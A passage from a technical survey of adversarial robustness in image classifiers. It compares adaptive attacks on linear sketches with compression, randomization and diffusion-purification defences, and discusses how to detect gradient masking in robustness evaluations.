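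After at most m rounds, only a few dimensions of the row space are left and the responder makes frequent mistakes. The attack works on any matrix unless m is almost as large as n, and the number of queries grows only as a power of m and B. Because the attack runs in polynomial time, Hardt and Woodruff conclude that cryptography designed to resist polynomial-time attackers cannot protect the sketch. This weakens the case for treating A as a key. Unlike a cipher, whose outputs are meant to look random, a sketch has to give useful answers.

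The result extends to compressed sensing. Some recovery methods guarantee an ℓ2 error of at most a constant times the ℓ2 norm of what remains after removing the signal's largest coefficients. For a random matrix with few rows, this guarantee holds with high probability for any signal chosen independently of the matrix. Hardt and Woodruff show that an adaptive attacker can find a signal that violates it unless the number of measurements is proportional to the signal's dimension n, which leaves little compression. Guarantees that cover all signals at once, such as those based on the restricted isometry property, still hold against such an attacker, but their error bounds are looser.

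The original attack needs queries with arbitrary real numbers, while digital images consist of whole numbers. In *Lifting Linear Sketches*, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2025) replace the Gaussian queries with a whole-number version and prove that the attack still works on sketches whose entries are also whole numbers of limited size.

### About m² queries are enough

Some responders can answer about m² adaptive queries at constant accuracy, ignoring logarithmic factors. They add random noise to each estimate or compute it from a random part of the sketch, so that each answer reveals less about A. For years it was unclear whether a better matrix or answering rule could handle many more queries.

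*The Cost of Compression* (Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) describes an attack that sends about m² queries in one batch. Each query has one large entry, which varies from query to query, and faint Gaussian noise in many other positions. The responder answers +1 for "long" and −1 for "short". The attacker multiplies each noise vector by the answer to its query, adds up the results and scales the sum to length 1.

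The answer is slightly more likely to be +1 when the noise makes the sketch look too long. Each query therefore adds an amount of order 1/m in a direction that misleads the responder, for a total of about r/m after r queries. The noise vectors otherwise point in unrelated directions, so the length of their sum grows only like √r. Dividing r/m by √r gives a misleading component of about √r/m, which becomes large once r reaches m².

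This attack guarantees that either the responder gets a constant fraction of the queries wrong, or the final vector fools the best possible estimator for those queries, which may not be the estimator that the responder uses. The proof requires n to be at least of the order of m², but in experiments with m between 100 and 1,000, the attack worked even when n was only two to ten times m. Adding noise to the estimates slowed the attack but made the first answers less accurate.

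Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, removed the either/or. Their responder has unlimited computing power and knows A, the attack, all previous queries and the distribution of the next one. It may change its answering rule after every query. The only thing it does not know is the current vector, which it receives as a sketch. For any fixed A with n greater than 40m, the attack needs at most a constant times

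m + α²m² log(2 + α²m)

queries, where α is the relative accuracy that the responder is trying to achieve. With probability at least 0.9, it finds a run of queries on which nearly half the answers have a relative error of the order of α. A responder that guesses between "short" and "long" is wrong half the time, so no attack could force a much higher rate.

The queries again combine one large entry with noise, but the attacker now reshapes the noise between rounds. If the responder made many mistakes in a round, the attack has succeeded and stops. Otherwise, the correlation between the answers and the noise shows how to stretch the noise so that its sketch resembles that of the large entry. Accurate answers therefore help the attacker find queries that no responder could answer well. At constant accuracy, the attack needs about as many queries as the known defences can withstand, up to logarithmic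 factors, so no new answering rule can do substantially better.

For m = 307, m² is 94,249, which indicates only the scale because the theorem leaves out a constant factor and the logarithm adds a factor of almost 6 when α is 1. The theorem also requires n to exceed 12,280, so it does not cover a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values. For images of that size, it covers at most 76 measurements. A 224 × 224 colour image, with about 150,000 values, easily meets the condition for m = 307.

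More accurate answers are easier to exploit. If the responder is designed to answer with a relative error of about 1/√m (6% for m = 307), the attack needs only on the order of m queries.

### From lengths to labels

A classifier has an easier task than these responders, because it only has to handle images near those it was trained on and the attacker has to stay within a perturbation budget. The null-space trick also fails against a classifier, because adding a null-space vector to an image changes neither Ax nor the label. Keeping the same label is a mistake only if the vector changes what the picture shows, which a small perturbation does not do.

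The row space is useful to an attacker in a different way, because the most damaging perturbation lies entirely within it, as the linear example showed. Someone who has learned the row space of a secret A knows A up to an invertible m × m matrix, and can train a substitute network on projections that carry the same information as the defender's. But an attacker who wants one wrong label doesn't need to learn the whole row space. Rusu and colleagues ran Square Attack against JPEG compression, with up to ten attempts of 10,000 queries per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It cut accuracy from 88.15% to 5.36% at one compression setting and from 81.17% to 6.34% at another.

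Ahmadian and colleagues see a similarity between the two problems because many attacks on image classifiers also add up small random changes that each push the output slightly in the wanted direction. The researchers ask whether the linear parts of image networks, especially in the early layers, explain some of the networks' vulnerability. They suggest that noise unknown to the attacker, added to the input or inside the network, might help. Their theorem does not settle either point.

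Cohen and Stemmer consider a system that keeps its linear compression fixed but refits the predictor behind it to every new kind of query. In their model, the best predictor uses only one number computed from the sketch. Their attack is even more efficient against responders that use only this number, including those that add noise to it, round it or clip it. They leave open when a trained network behaves like this. They propose that defences either limit what the answers reveal or replace the compression from time to time, so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date.

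### Redrawing the matrix for every input

The second proposal, taken to its extreme, is to draw a new A for each input. The attacker can then no longer build up knowledge of one matrix, but can use EOT to look for a perturbation that works on most draws. Plain PGD is often enough. Gao and colleagues tested it against a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. Fifty steps of PGD, with one random draw per step, fooled the system on all 1,000 ImageNet images tested.

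More randomness makes attacks harder but also makes the classifier less accurate, so defenders train it on randomly transformed images to recover accuracy. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the protection. If the classifier became invariant to the transformation, meaning that it gave the same label for every random draw of it as for the original image, an attacker could ignore the transformation.

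They illustrate this with a single number x as the input. Inputs from class +1 are normally distributed around 1, and those from class −1 around −1, both with variance 1. The best classifier uses the sign of x, and the attacker can shift x by up to ε. The defence adds a random number θ with mean 1 and variance σ² before classification. The figures in the table follow from their formulas with ε = 0.5 and σ = 1.

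| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The random shift raises Gao and colleagues' measure, shown in the third column, from 82.2% to 85.7%. Retraining moves the decision threshold to 1, which recovers some clean accuracy but loses some of that gain. A majority vote over many draws cancels the randomness completely and restores the undefended classifier and its weakness. Gao and colleagues prove that in this setting, protection always falls as the classifier becomes more invariant to the transformation. They observed the same decline in image networks during fine-tuning on transformed images.

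The last column counts all inputs, including those that the system gets wrong without an attack. By this measure, the undefended classifier does better than both random ones, because the shift causes more errors than it prevents. In this example, the apparent gain in robustness comes from leaving out the inputs that the defence itself misclassified.

The same thing happens with a random projection and a linear classifier, because the average score over all draws equals the score without the projection. Averaging over enough draws to remove the errors on clean images therefore also removes the projection's effect on adversarial images.

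Taran and colleagues made the related criticism that, without a key, a classifier trained on many random transformations works well only on average. They preferred a fixed key so that each network could specialise in one transformation. The defender therefore has to choose between keeping the transformation fixed and changing it. A network can learn a fixed transformation well, but an attacker can learn it too. If the transformation keeps changing, the network can handle it only by becoming less sensitive to it.

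### Disguising the scores

A defender who worries only about attackers without access to the weights can leave the projection unchanged and obscure the model's outputs instead. Most query-based attacks, such as Square Attack, keep a change to the image only if it reduces the correct label's lead in the returned scores. Existing defences add noise to the input or output, or multiply the scores by a random factor.

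Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, argue that such randomness only delays an attacker, who can average repeated answers or make more queries. As a rough calculation, suppose each score carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker wants to detect a change of 0.01. With N queries at each of the two images, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 0.1·√(2/N). Reducing this to 0.005 takes 800 queries per image, or 1,600 for one comparison. That may stop an attacker who pays per query or whom the provider cuts off. But the number of queries needed grows only with the square of the noise's standard deviation, and larger noise also makes the scores less useful to honest users.

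Their own defence is deterministic, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. It changes the scores so that the gradient an attacker estimates points as far away from the true one as possible, while keeping the top label the same and limiting how much the scores change. They report lower attack success than earlier defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with no loss of clean accuracy.

A deterministic disguise is also weak, because an attacker can study it. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, demonstrate this on an earlier defence called AAA. AAA remaps the top label's lead so that, over short stretches, the reported lead rises when the true lead falls. Their attack tries to lower the reported lead until it gets stuck, then tries to raise it, and keeps alternating. Accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

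Their replacement splits the remapping into short segments that alternately rise and fall. In one example, a true lead of 2.8 appears as 4.36, a lead of 2.0 as 1.8 and a lead of 1.2 as 3.24, so an attacker who makes steady progress sees the reported lead fall sharply and then rise. Fu and colleagues report that this resists the alternating attack and beats both AAA and a defence that adds noise to the input. However, it hides only small changes. The remapping never moves a lead out of its interval, which is 8 units wide in this example, so a change large enough to cross into the next interval still shows up as progress. Wider intervals would hide more but distort the reported confidence further.

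Both 2026 defences leave every label unchanged, so they remove no adversarial examples. Fu and colleagues say that theirs has no effect on attacks that use only labels. The same must be true of Javeri and colleagues' defence, and neither defence can stop a perturbation computed on another network.

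## What robustness is left after strong attacks?

Some preprocessing protects an ordinary network against strong adaptive attacks. On ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a network defended by the best learned codecs or diffusion models still classifies roughly a fifth to a third of images correctly. These defences replace the image with a new, realistic one that a trained model generates, and use neither random projections nor sparse recovery. Adversarial training still gives better results at this budget.

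Simpler compression still fails on newer tasks. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences on web-shop pages like those AI agents read. Under an attack that did not account for the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with random noise. An adaptive attack, using BPDA and two noise draws per step, cut these to 8.3% and 12.1%.

### Codecs that invent realistic detail

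A codec compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Learned codecs do this with neural networks. Some are trained only to keep the rebuilt image close to the original, which tends to blur fine detail. Others are also trained to make their output resemble real photographs. If compression loses the texture of a tree's leaves, a codec of this second kind generates a plausible replacement.

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested six codecs in front of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Two of the codecs, MRIC and CRDR, have a realism setting, and HiFiC is a realistic counterpart to Hyperprior. The main attack was ten steps of PGD with gradients through the codec. The other attacks were BPDA with the identity, BPDA with a small network trained to imitate the codec, an attack that maximises the codec's distortion of the image, and one that uses gradients from a different realism setting.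 The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy under the most effective attack on each codec.

| Codec | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 5.19% | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 0.98% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| HiFiC (realistic) | 61.53% | 11.83% | 6.65% | 1.80% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 16.43% | 4.98% | 0.34% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.80% | 26.68% | 12.20% | 2.90% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.06% | 39.00% | 21.10% | 6.40% |
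| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 16.30% | 8.60% | 2.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 34.50% | 21.18% | 7.98% |

Hyperprior shows why testing with one kind of attack is not enough. PGD using the defence's own gradients left 78.84% accuracy at 4/255, no lower than on clean images, and replacing the gradient with random numbers worked equally well. Attacking through the imitation network reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

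In all three pairs, the realistic version is more robust. Realism can't be the only factor, though, because MRIC with low realism is more robust than the realistic HiFiC at every budget.

Ten steps of PGD were also too few. On a subset of 5,000 images at 4/255, the accuracy of high-realism CRDR fell from 36.10% after 10 steps to 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. With low realism, it fell from 16.24% to 7.68%. The high-realism version's better clean accuracy explains only part of the remaining gap, since after 400 steps it keeps 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for the low-realism version.

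Räber and colleagues argue that this robustness is genuine, because accuracy falls to nearly zero when they raise the budget to 16/255. That rules out complete gradient masking like Hyperprior's, but partial masking could still inflate the scores at smaller budgets. They found some evidence of partial masking, as the loss around an attacked image varied about six times as much with CRDR as without it, at both realism settings.

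They also tested compressing an image repeatedly. With 50 rounds of JPEG and a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 67.92% when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but only 7.10% when the attacker computed them through one. CRDR was also easier to attack when the attacker computed gradients through fewer rounds than the defence used.

### From sparse images to generated ones

Realistic codecs belong to a longer move away from sparsity. Most sparse combinations of cosine waves look nothing like photographs, so sparsity describes real images only loosely. In 2017 Bora and colleagues proposed compressed sensing with a generative model, a network G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. Given measurements y = Ax + e, their method looks for the z that minimises

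‖A·G(z) − y‖²

and returns G(z). The assumption that x is sparse becomes the assumption that G can produce something close to x.

The earlier limit on recovery error still applies. If G can produce two images 2ε apart, a perturbation of size ε can move either one to the point halfway between them, so no method can guarantee an error below ε for both.

Defense-GAN (2018) runs the same search on the whole image, with A as the identity matrix. BPDA succeeded against it 45% of the time on MNIST.

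DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It first mixes the received image x with noise,

√a·x + √(1 − a)·noise,

where a is between 0 and 1. The noise is meant to bury the perturbation while leaving the main shapes visible. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps and fills in the missing detail.

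### How DiffPure's score fell

DiffPure's developers reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. They used approximate gradients because the usual calculation stores the results of every denoising step and runs out of memory. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommended PGD with full gradients, averaged over random draws. Liu and Wei (2025) report in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that accuracy under this attack was 46.84%.

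Gradient checkpointing solves the memory problem by saving only the intermediate images and recomputing each step during the backward pass, which roughly doubles the time. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found faults in every earlier implementation it examined. In some, rounding probably made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass.

BPDA is no substitute for exact gradients here. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* that BPDA with 20 random draws left DiffPure with 86.08% accuracy, while exact gradients left it with 42.75%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that a diffusion model, unlike JPEG or blurring, changes even clean images substantially, so the identity function approximates it poorly.

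The robustness score also depends on how the evaluator counts random failures. Suppose the system misclassifies an altered image on 20% of random draws. A majority vote over many draws will almost always be right, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) therefore criticises tests that purify each image only once.

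| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Developers, approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues, prediction combined over 50 draws | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten draws | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, one error in ten counts as failure | 17.19% |

The rows use different networks and samples of a few hundred images, so differences of a few points mean little. The large gap is between the last two rows, which come from the same attack. A spam filter that classifies each message once and lets senders retry would be closer to the 17% case. The 39% case is closer to a system that purifies every image ten times and takes a vote, which requires ten times as much computation.

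Evaluators can also make an attack look too strong. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues reran its attack and tested the saved images on 50 fresh draws of the defence's randomness, accuracy was 61.57%. They warn against counting an attack as successful the first time a randomised defence misclassifies an image.

Other purifiers lost more accuracy. The random defence in *Stochastic Security*, which uses a different kind of generative model, had a reported accuracy of 54.9%. Du and colleagues trained a version with smoother activation functions so that they could use exact gradients, and that version's accuracy was 6.08%. MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the received image only as a guide. Its reported accuracy was 92.67%, but the original attack did not compute gradients through the guidance. When Kassis and colleagues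 included those gradients, accuracy was 25.78% with a majority vote over 128 draws.

They also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 0% on ImageNet and about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote. The attack is limited by a score for visible difference instead of an ℓ∞ budget, so these figures do not belong in the table. The results show that robustness within an ℓ∞ budget need not extend to other changes that people would hardly notice.

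Developers of new purifiers have taken some of this into account. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, and runs the attack with full gradients.

### Why realistic reconstruction helps

Räber and colleagues suggest that realism helps because it keeps the rebuilt image close to the kind of photographs the classifier was trained on, and because the invented detail hides what remains of the perturbation.

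Liu and Wei looked for a similar effect in diffusion models and did not find it. Purification made attacked images more like natural ones as a group, but the models that did this best were not consistently the most robust. On CIFAR-10, purification also moved attacked images further from the originals, raising the average ℓ2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. A theorem that guarantees accurate recovery therefore cannot explain the protection.

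The more a model shrank the differences between similar images, the more real robustness it added. With the random numbers fixed, purification reduced the radius of a cluster of slightly different images from 1.00 to 0.24. The rest of the measured robustness came from the random draws, which gave the attacker a poor direction. Liu and Wei class this as gradient masking, and averaging did not fully remove it. They note that an earlier study found only 16.8% accuracy for diffusion purification when it controlled the randomness.

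The shrinking mainly affects changes that lead away from natural images, while changes that turn one natural image into another largely survive, as they do in sparse recovery. To get past a better image model, an attacker therefore has to make changes that look more like part of the picture.

The two explanations may be compatible, because turning up a codec's realism setting could also change how strongly it shrinks differences. Räber and colleagues did not measure this effect.

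### When compression makes attacks easier

Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compress the image before the attacker changes it, as might happen with a picture that a social media platform has already processed. The changed image then goes straight to the classifier, so compression cannot remove the perturbation.

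Their headline comparisons exaggerate the effect. By default, PGD on compressed images had a budget of 0.02 and ten steps, while ordinary PGD had 2/255, or about 0.008, and five steps. A separate test on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 uses equal budgets:

| Budget | FGSM | JPEG, then FGSM | PGD | JPEG, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.10% | 38.20% | 28.50% | 22.10% |
| 0.04 | 22.80% | 19.50% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
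| 0.08 | 4.50% | 3.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Compression lowers accuracy by at most about six points here, and some of that drop would occur without an attack. On ImageNet, JPEG compression at a stronger setting reduced ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 67.28% to 54.67%.

Evans and colleagues say the loss occurs because compression brings the boundaries between classes closer to the image. Their proof does not establish this, because it uses a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change. Such a limit guarantees a minimum distance to the boundary, but they state it as a maximum.

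Their measurements are more useful. They made many slightly altered versions of each of 100 correctly classified images, then compressed them, as a defence would. Fewer versions kept the right label as JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, but some of that decline may come from images that the network would misclassify after compression even without the alterations.

Another test reversed the order of the main one, applying JPEG compression after an FGSM attack. This raised accuracy from 23.38% to 45.86%, but the attack did not account for the compression, so the gain is weak evidence that compression works as a defence.

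### Sparse principal components

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compares ordinary and sparse principal component analysis as preprocessing for a small classifier. The ordinary version gives nearly every pixel some weight in every component, while the sparse version forces most of the weights to zero.

For a linear classifier with weights u on the projected image Wx, they certify that no perturbation can change the label if its ℓ∞ size is below

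m(x)/‖Wᵀu‖₁,

where m(x) is the margin, the amount by which the score favours the right class. For ℓ2 perturbations, the ℓ2 norm replaces the ℓ1 norm. This is the linear attack formula from earlier, solved for the budget, and it holds for any matrix W, including a random one.

Sparsity can help because it shrinks a component's ℓ1 norm, the sum of its absolute weights. A component of length 1 spread equally over MNIST's 784 pixels has an ℓ1 norm of 28. If it uses only 5% of the pixels, the norm is about 6, so an ℓ∞ attacker can change its output less than a quarter as much. But a sparse component also captures less of the signal. If every pixel carries the same evidence for the right class, the margin shrinks by the same factor as the norm, and the certified budget is unchanged. Steunou and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity does not guarantee larger margins.

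The argument is weaker for ℓ2 budgets. The bound depends on the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This factor is exactly 1 for ordinary principal components and at least 1 for any matrix whose rows have length 1, as W's do. Sparsity therefore cannot improve the bound.

The experiments replace the linear classifier with a network that has two hidden layers, so the certificates no longer apply. The tasks were classifying MNIST digits and telling aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images, using 100 to 200 components. On MNIST under FGSM at a budget of 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse components but fell below 80% with ordinary ones. At a budget of 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse components and close to chance with ordinary ones. The gap was even wider under PGD with 40 steps.

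These attacks are fairer than those most projection defences have faced, because the projection is linear and fixed, so PGD gets exact gradients through the whole system. Sparse components also had a slight advantage under Square Attack. The evaluation doesn't include AutoAttack or a comparison with adversarial training. The results support choosing sparse components over ordinary ones on small, simple images, but don't show whether the advantage would hold on larger ones.

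### Compressible networks

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies the compressibility of the network itself rather than of its input. It looks at networks whose weights are easy to compress because a few units or directions dominate each layer.

Suppose a layer stretches each of four perpendicular directions by a factor of 1. A more compressible layer of the same overall size might stretch them by 2, 0, 0 and 0. An attacker can then double the effect of a perturbation, without making it larger, by pointing it along the first direction. Barsbey and colleagues derive an upper bound on a network's sensitivity that rises as its weights become more concentrated in this way.

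An upper bound does not prove that a network is vulnerable, so the experiments matter more. Robust accuracy under attack by a self-tuning version of PGD fell as several kinds of network were made more compressible. Adversarial training raised robustness overall but did not remove the decline. Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many images.

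This is not direct evidence against random projection, because a matrix with perpendicular rows of equal length stretches every direction it keeps by the same amount. But training a network to have few dominant directions as a defence is likely to make it less robust.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Räber and colleagues tested, with and without CRDR, eleven leading ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. All eleven are built on adversarial training. The table compares them with preprocessing defences at 4/255.

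| System on ImageNet | Clean | Attacked | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with realistic CRDR | 62.0% | 36.1% | PGD, 10 steps |
| ResNet-50 with realistic CRDR | 62.0% | 19.2% | PGD, 400 steps |
| ResNet-50 with DiffPure | 77% | 22% | PGD with EOT, 50 steps |
| WideResNet-50-2 with DiffPure | 81% | 34% | PGD with EOT, 50 steps |
| Eleven RobustBench models | 75.9–81.5% | 58.0–70.7% | PGD, 10 steps |

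The DiffPure rows come from Du and colleagues and cover only 100 images. The RobustBench models are newer and mostly larger than ResNet-50, and AutoAttack would probably lower their scores. Even so, under the same ten-step attack, the weakest of them scores about 22 points higher than the ordinary network with CRDR.

Adding CRDR to the robust models lowered the accuracy of all eleven, by 1.4 to 2.7 points on clean images and by 3.9 to 6.0 points under attack at 4/255. Räber and colleagues think that the codec may discard details these models rely on, or that the models have adapted too closely to their exact training images.

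On smaller images, purification has a clearer advantage in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure scored 93.33% on clean images and 42.75% under attack in tests by Du and colleagues. In Dong and Xu's experiments, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a smaller network, scored 81.84% on clean images and 47.69% under AutoAttack. A defender who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer DiffPure.

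Even the most robust CIFAR-100 model that Evans and colleagues list from RobustBench has only 42.66% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 75.22% on clean images.

Preprocessing also slows every classification. In Räber and colleagues' timings, ResNet-50 classifies 100 images in half a second, CRDR adds 1.5 seconds, and a diffusion purifier takes more than an hour. Adversarial training makes the network slower to train but doesn't slow classification.

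## How can a test tell real robustness from hidden gradients?

An attack can fail because the image has no adversarial example within the budget, or because the attack missed one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose defences, and they think this is largely because security evaluations are hard to do well. No test can prove that an attack missed nothing, but several quick tests can show that the attack is not working.

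### Three ways to lose a gradient

A defence masks gradients when adversarial examples exist but an attacker cannot find them by following the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, found masking in seven, and distinguished three forms of it.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because of a step such as rounding or selecting the largest coefficients. Suppose an image is a single pixel with value 0.62, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.2. The defence rounds the value to the nearest tenth, and the classifier outputs "cat" if the result is above 0.45. Lowering the pixel to 0.44, which rounds to 0.4, changes the output. But the slope of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so PGD never moves from its starting point.

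Stochastic gradients change with every random draw of the defence, which is the problem that EOT addresses.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. Over 50 rounds, multiplying the gradient by 0.8 each time shrinks it to about 1/70,000 of its original size, while multiplying by 1.2 makes it about 9,000 times larger. PGD under an ℓ∞ budget uses only the gradient's signs, so it can still succeed with a tiny gradient, but if the gradient shrinks far enough, rounding errors determine the signs.

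A compressed-sensing defence can suffer from all three, since it may select coefficients, use a random mask and run for dozens of rounds.

### The warning signs

Giving an attacker more options cannot make the best possible attack weaker. Four of the five warning signs of hidden gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* follow from this.

- **One step does more damage than many.** An iterative attack should do better than a single step, because it can correct its direction as it goes. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
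- **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** Someone who knows the weights can run any black-box attack too. When the black-box attack wins, as it did against thermometer encoding, the gradient is probably misleading the white-box one.
- **A larger budget does not lower accuracy.** An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can always submit a perturbation of size 8/255, so the true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. In practice it should fall clearly.
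- **Unbounded attacks do not reach 100% success.** If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier then has nothing to go on, so accuracy above chance means that the attack has failed.

The fifth sign is that random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks do not. In the rounding example, 7.5% of the allowed values change the answer, so 100 random guesses would almost certainly find one. In a real image, random changes mostly cancel out, so random search should do much worse than an attack with a working gradient, and this test therefore detects only severe masking.

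These signs can miss hidden gradients. Räber and colleagues' realistic codecs passed the budget test despite some evidence of partial gradient masking. A sign can also appear when gradients are not hidden, for example because a black-box attack was badly configured.

Gradients that look like recognisable pictures do not prove that a network is robust, though some developers offer them as evidence. Many robust networks have such gradients, but so did ME-Net, whose robustness turned out to be modest. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) explains that a 2024 defence combining predictions made at several image resolutions had them too. AutoAttack's success rate against that defence levelled off at 52% on CIFAR-100, while an adaptive attack using only known techniques exceeded 85%.

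### Testing the attack

A standard set of attacks at least prevents developers from choosing a weak one. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack has a version for randomised models, which keeps the two self-tuning forms of PGD, averages the gradient over 20 random draws at each step, and drops FAB and Square Attack. Twenty draws may be too few for a very random defence, and the attack still needs a useful gradient. In *AttackBench*, Cinà et al. compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks and found that only a few outperform the rest. They recommend testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones.

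Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues test the attack itself by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it (*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, 2022).

1. Take an image and make many slightly altered copies, all well inside the budget.
2. Choose another altered copy near the edge of the budget.
3. Replace the network's last layer with a new one, trained to give the copies from step 1 one label and the copy from step 2 another.
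4. Run the original attack, unchanged, on the modified network.

Once the test has planted an adversarial example, a sound attack should find one for almost every image. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test, while stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed it. An attack that passes may still be weak, because the planted example may be easier to find than a natural one. But the test keeps the preprocessing in place, so it would expose a recovery step that blocks the gradient.

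*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences that do extra computation on each input. It found that none was significantly better than an ordinary fixed network with adversarial training, and that some weakened the network they were meant to protect. According to Peck and Goossens's summary of the recommendations, evaluators should run self-tuning PGD and Square Attack for many iterations, try transfer attacks, and check that the defence does not make an adversarially trained network less robust.

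Tramèr and colleagues rely less on checklists. For each of their thirteen defences they first read the paper for reasons why it might still be vulnerable, then studied the source code for more, and only then designed an attack. Several lessons recurred:

- Start with a simple attack, and add parts only when they help. Complicated ones often fail for reasons of their own, as both of ME-Net's adaptive attacks did.
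- Attack the whole defence, or something close to it, and find out which component is doing the work.
- Choose a loss that rises only when the input gets closer to being misclassified. If the loss can rise without that happening, PGD may maximise it and still fail.
- Try different ways of optimising the same loss, including ones that don't use gradients.
- If the defence includes adversarial training, use a strong attack in the training too.

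Attack code can also have bugs, and the team that broke the multi-resolution defence had to amend its own PGD attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* recommends saving the finished adversarial examples to disk and scoring them with a separate script that loads the original defence and data.

### Measuring a defence that answers at random

As the tests of DiffPure showed, the accuracy of a randomised defence depends on how the evaluator counts random failures. Let pᵢ be the share of random draws on which the system misclassifies attacked image i. If the attacker submits each image once, average accuracy is mean(1 − pᵢ). If the attacker may submit each image k times and needs only one success, accuracy is mean((1 − pᵢ)ᵏ). If the defender takes a majority vote over many draws, accuracy is roughly the share of images with pᵢ below one half.

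The table compares two systems that look the same under a single submission.

| System | One try | Ten tries | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets every image wrong on 10% of draws | 90% | 35% | Nearly 100% |
| Always gets the same 10% of images wrong | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) compare randomised defences with deterministic ones. Resending a failed image can work against a randomised defence but not a deterministic one. They argue that defenders should avoid randomness where they can, and that a truly robust defence loses nothing by giving it up.

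They also propose evaluating a randomised defence through a deterministic counterpart. For a random projection, that could mean fixing one matrix A, revealing it to the attacker and running PGD with exact gradients. If accuracy collapses, any robustness of the full system depends on the attacker not knowing which matrix will be drawn, and the evaluator's next step is to look for perturbations that work across many matrices. If accuracy stays high, the result is much easier to trust because the gradient has no noise.

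### The robust width defence as a test case

Peck and Goossens' robust width defence, which masks random frequencies and rebuilds the image, is a good candidate for these checks. With an ordinary WideResNet-101, it reportedly keeps 53.5% accuracy under a white-box attack with a budget of 4/255, which would be remarkable for a classical algorithm that needs no training. In Du and colleagues' tests at the same budget, DiffPure's best result was 34%.

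The table gives the main figures, along with those of an adversarially trained Swin Transformer that Peck and Goossens used for comparison.

| Network | Basis, rounds | White-box, 4/255 | Square Attack, 8/255 | Square Attack, 32/255 | Transfer, 8/255 | Transfer, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-101 | Wavelets, 51 | 53.5% | 58.0% | 51.1% | 37.0% | 37.3% |
| Swin-T | Wavelets, 64 | 43.4% | 52.0% | 42.7% | 29.1% | 27.1% |
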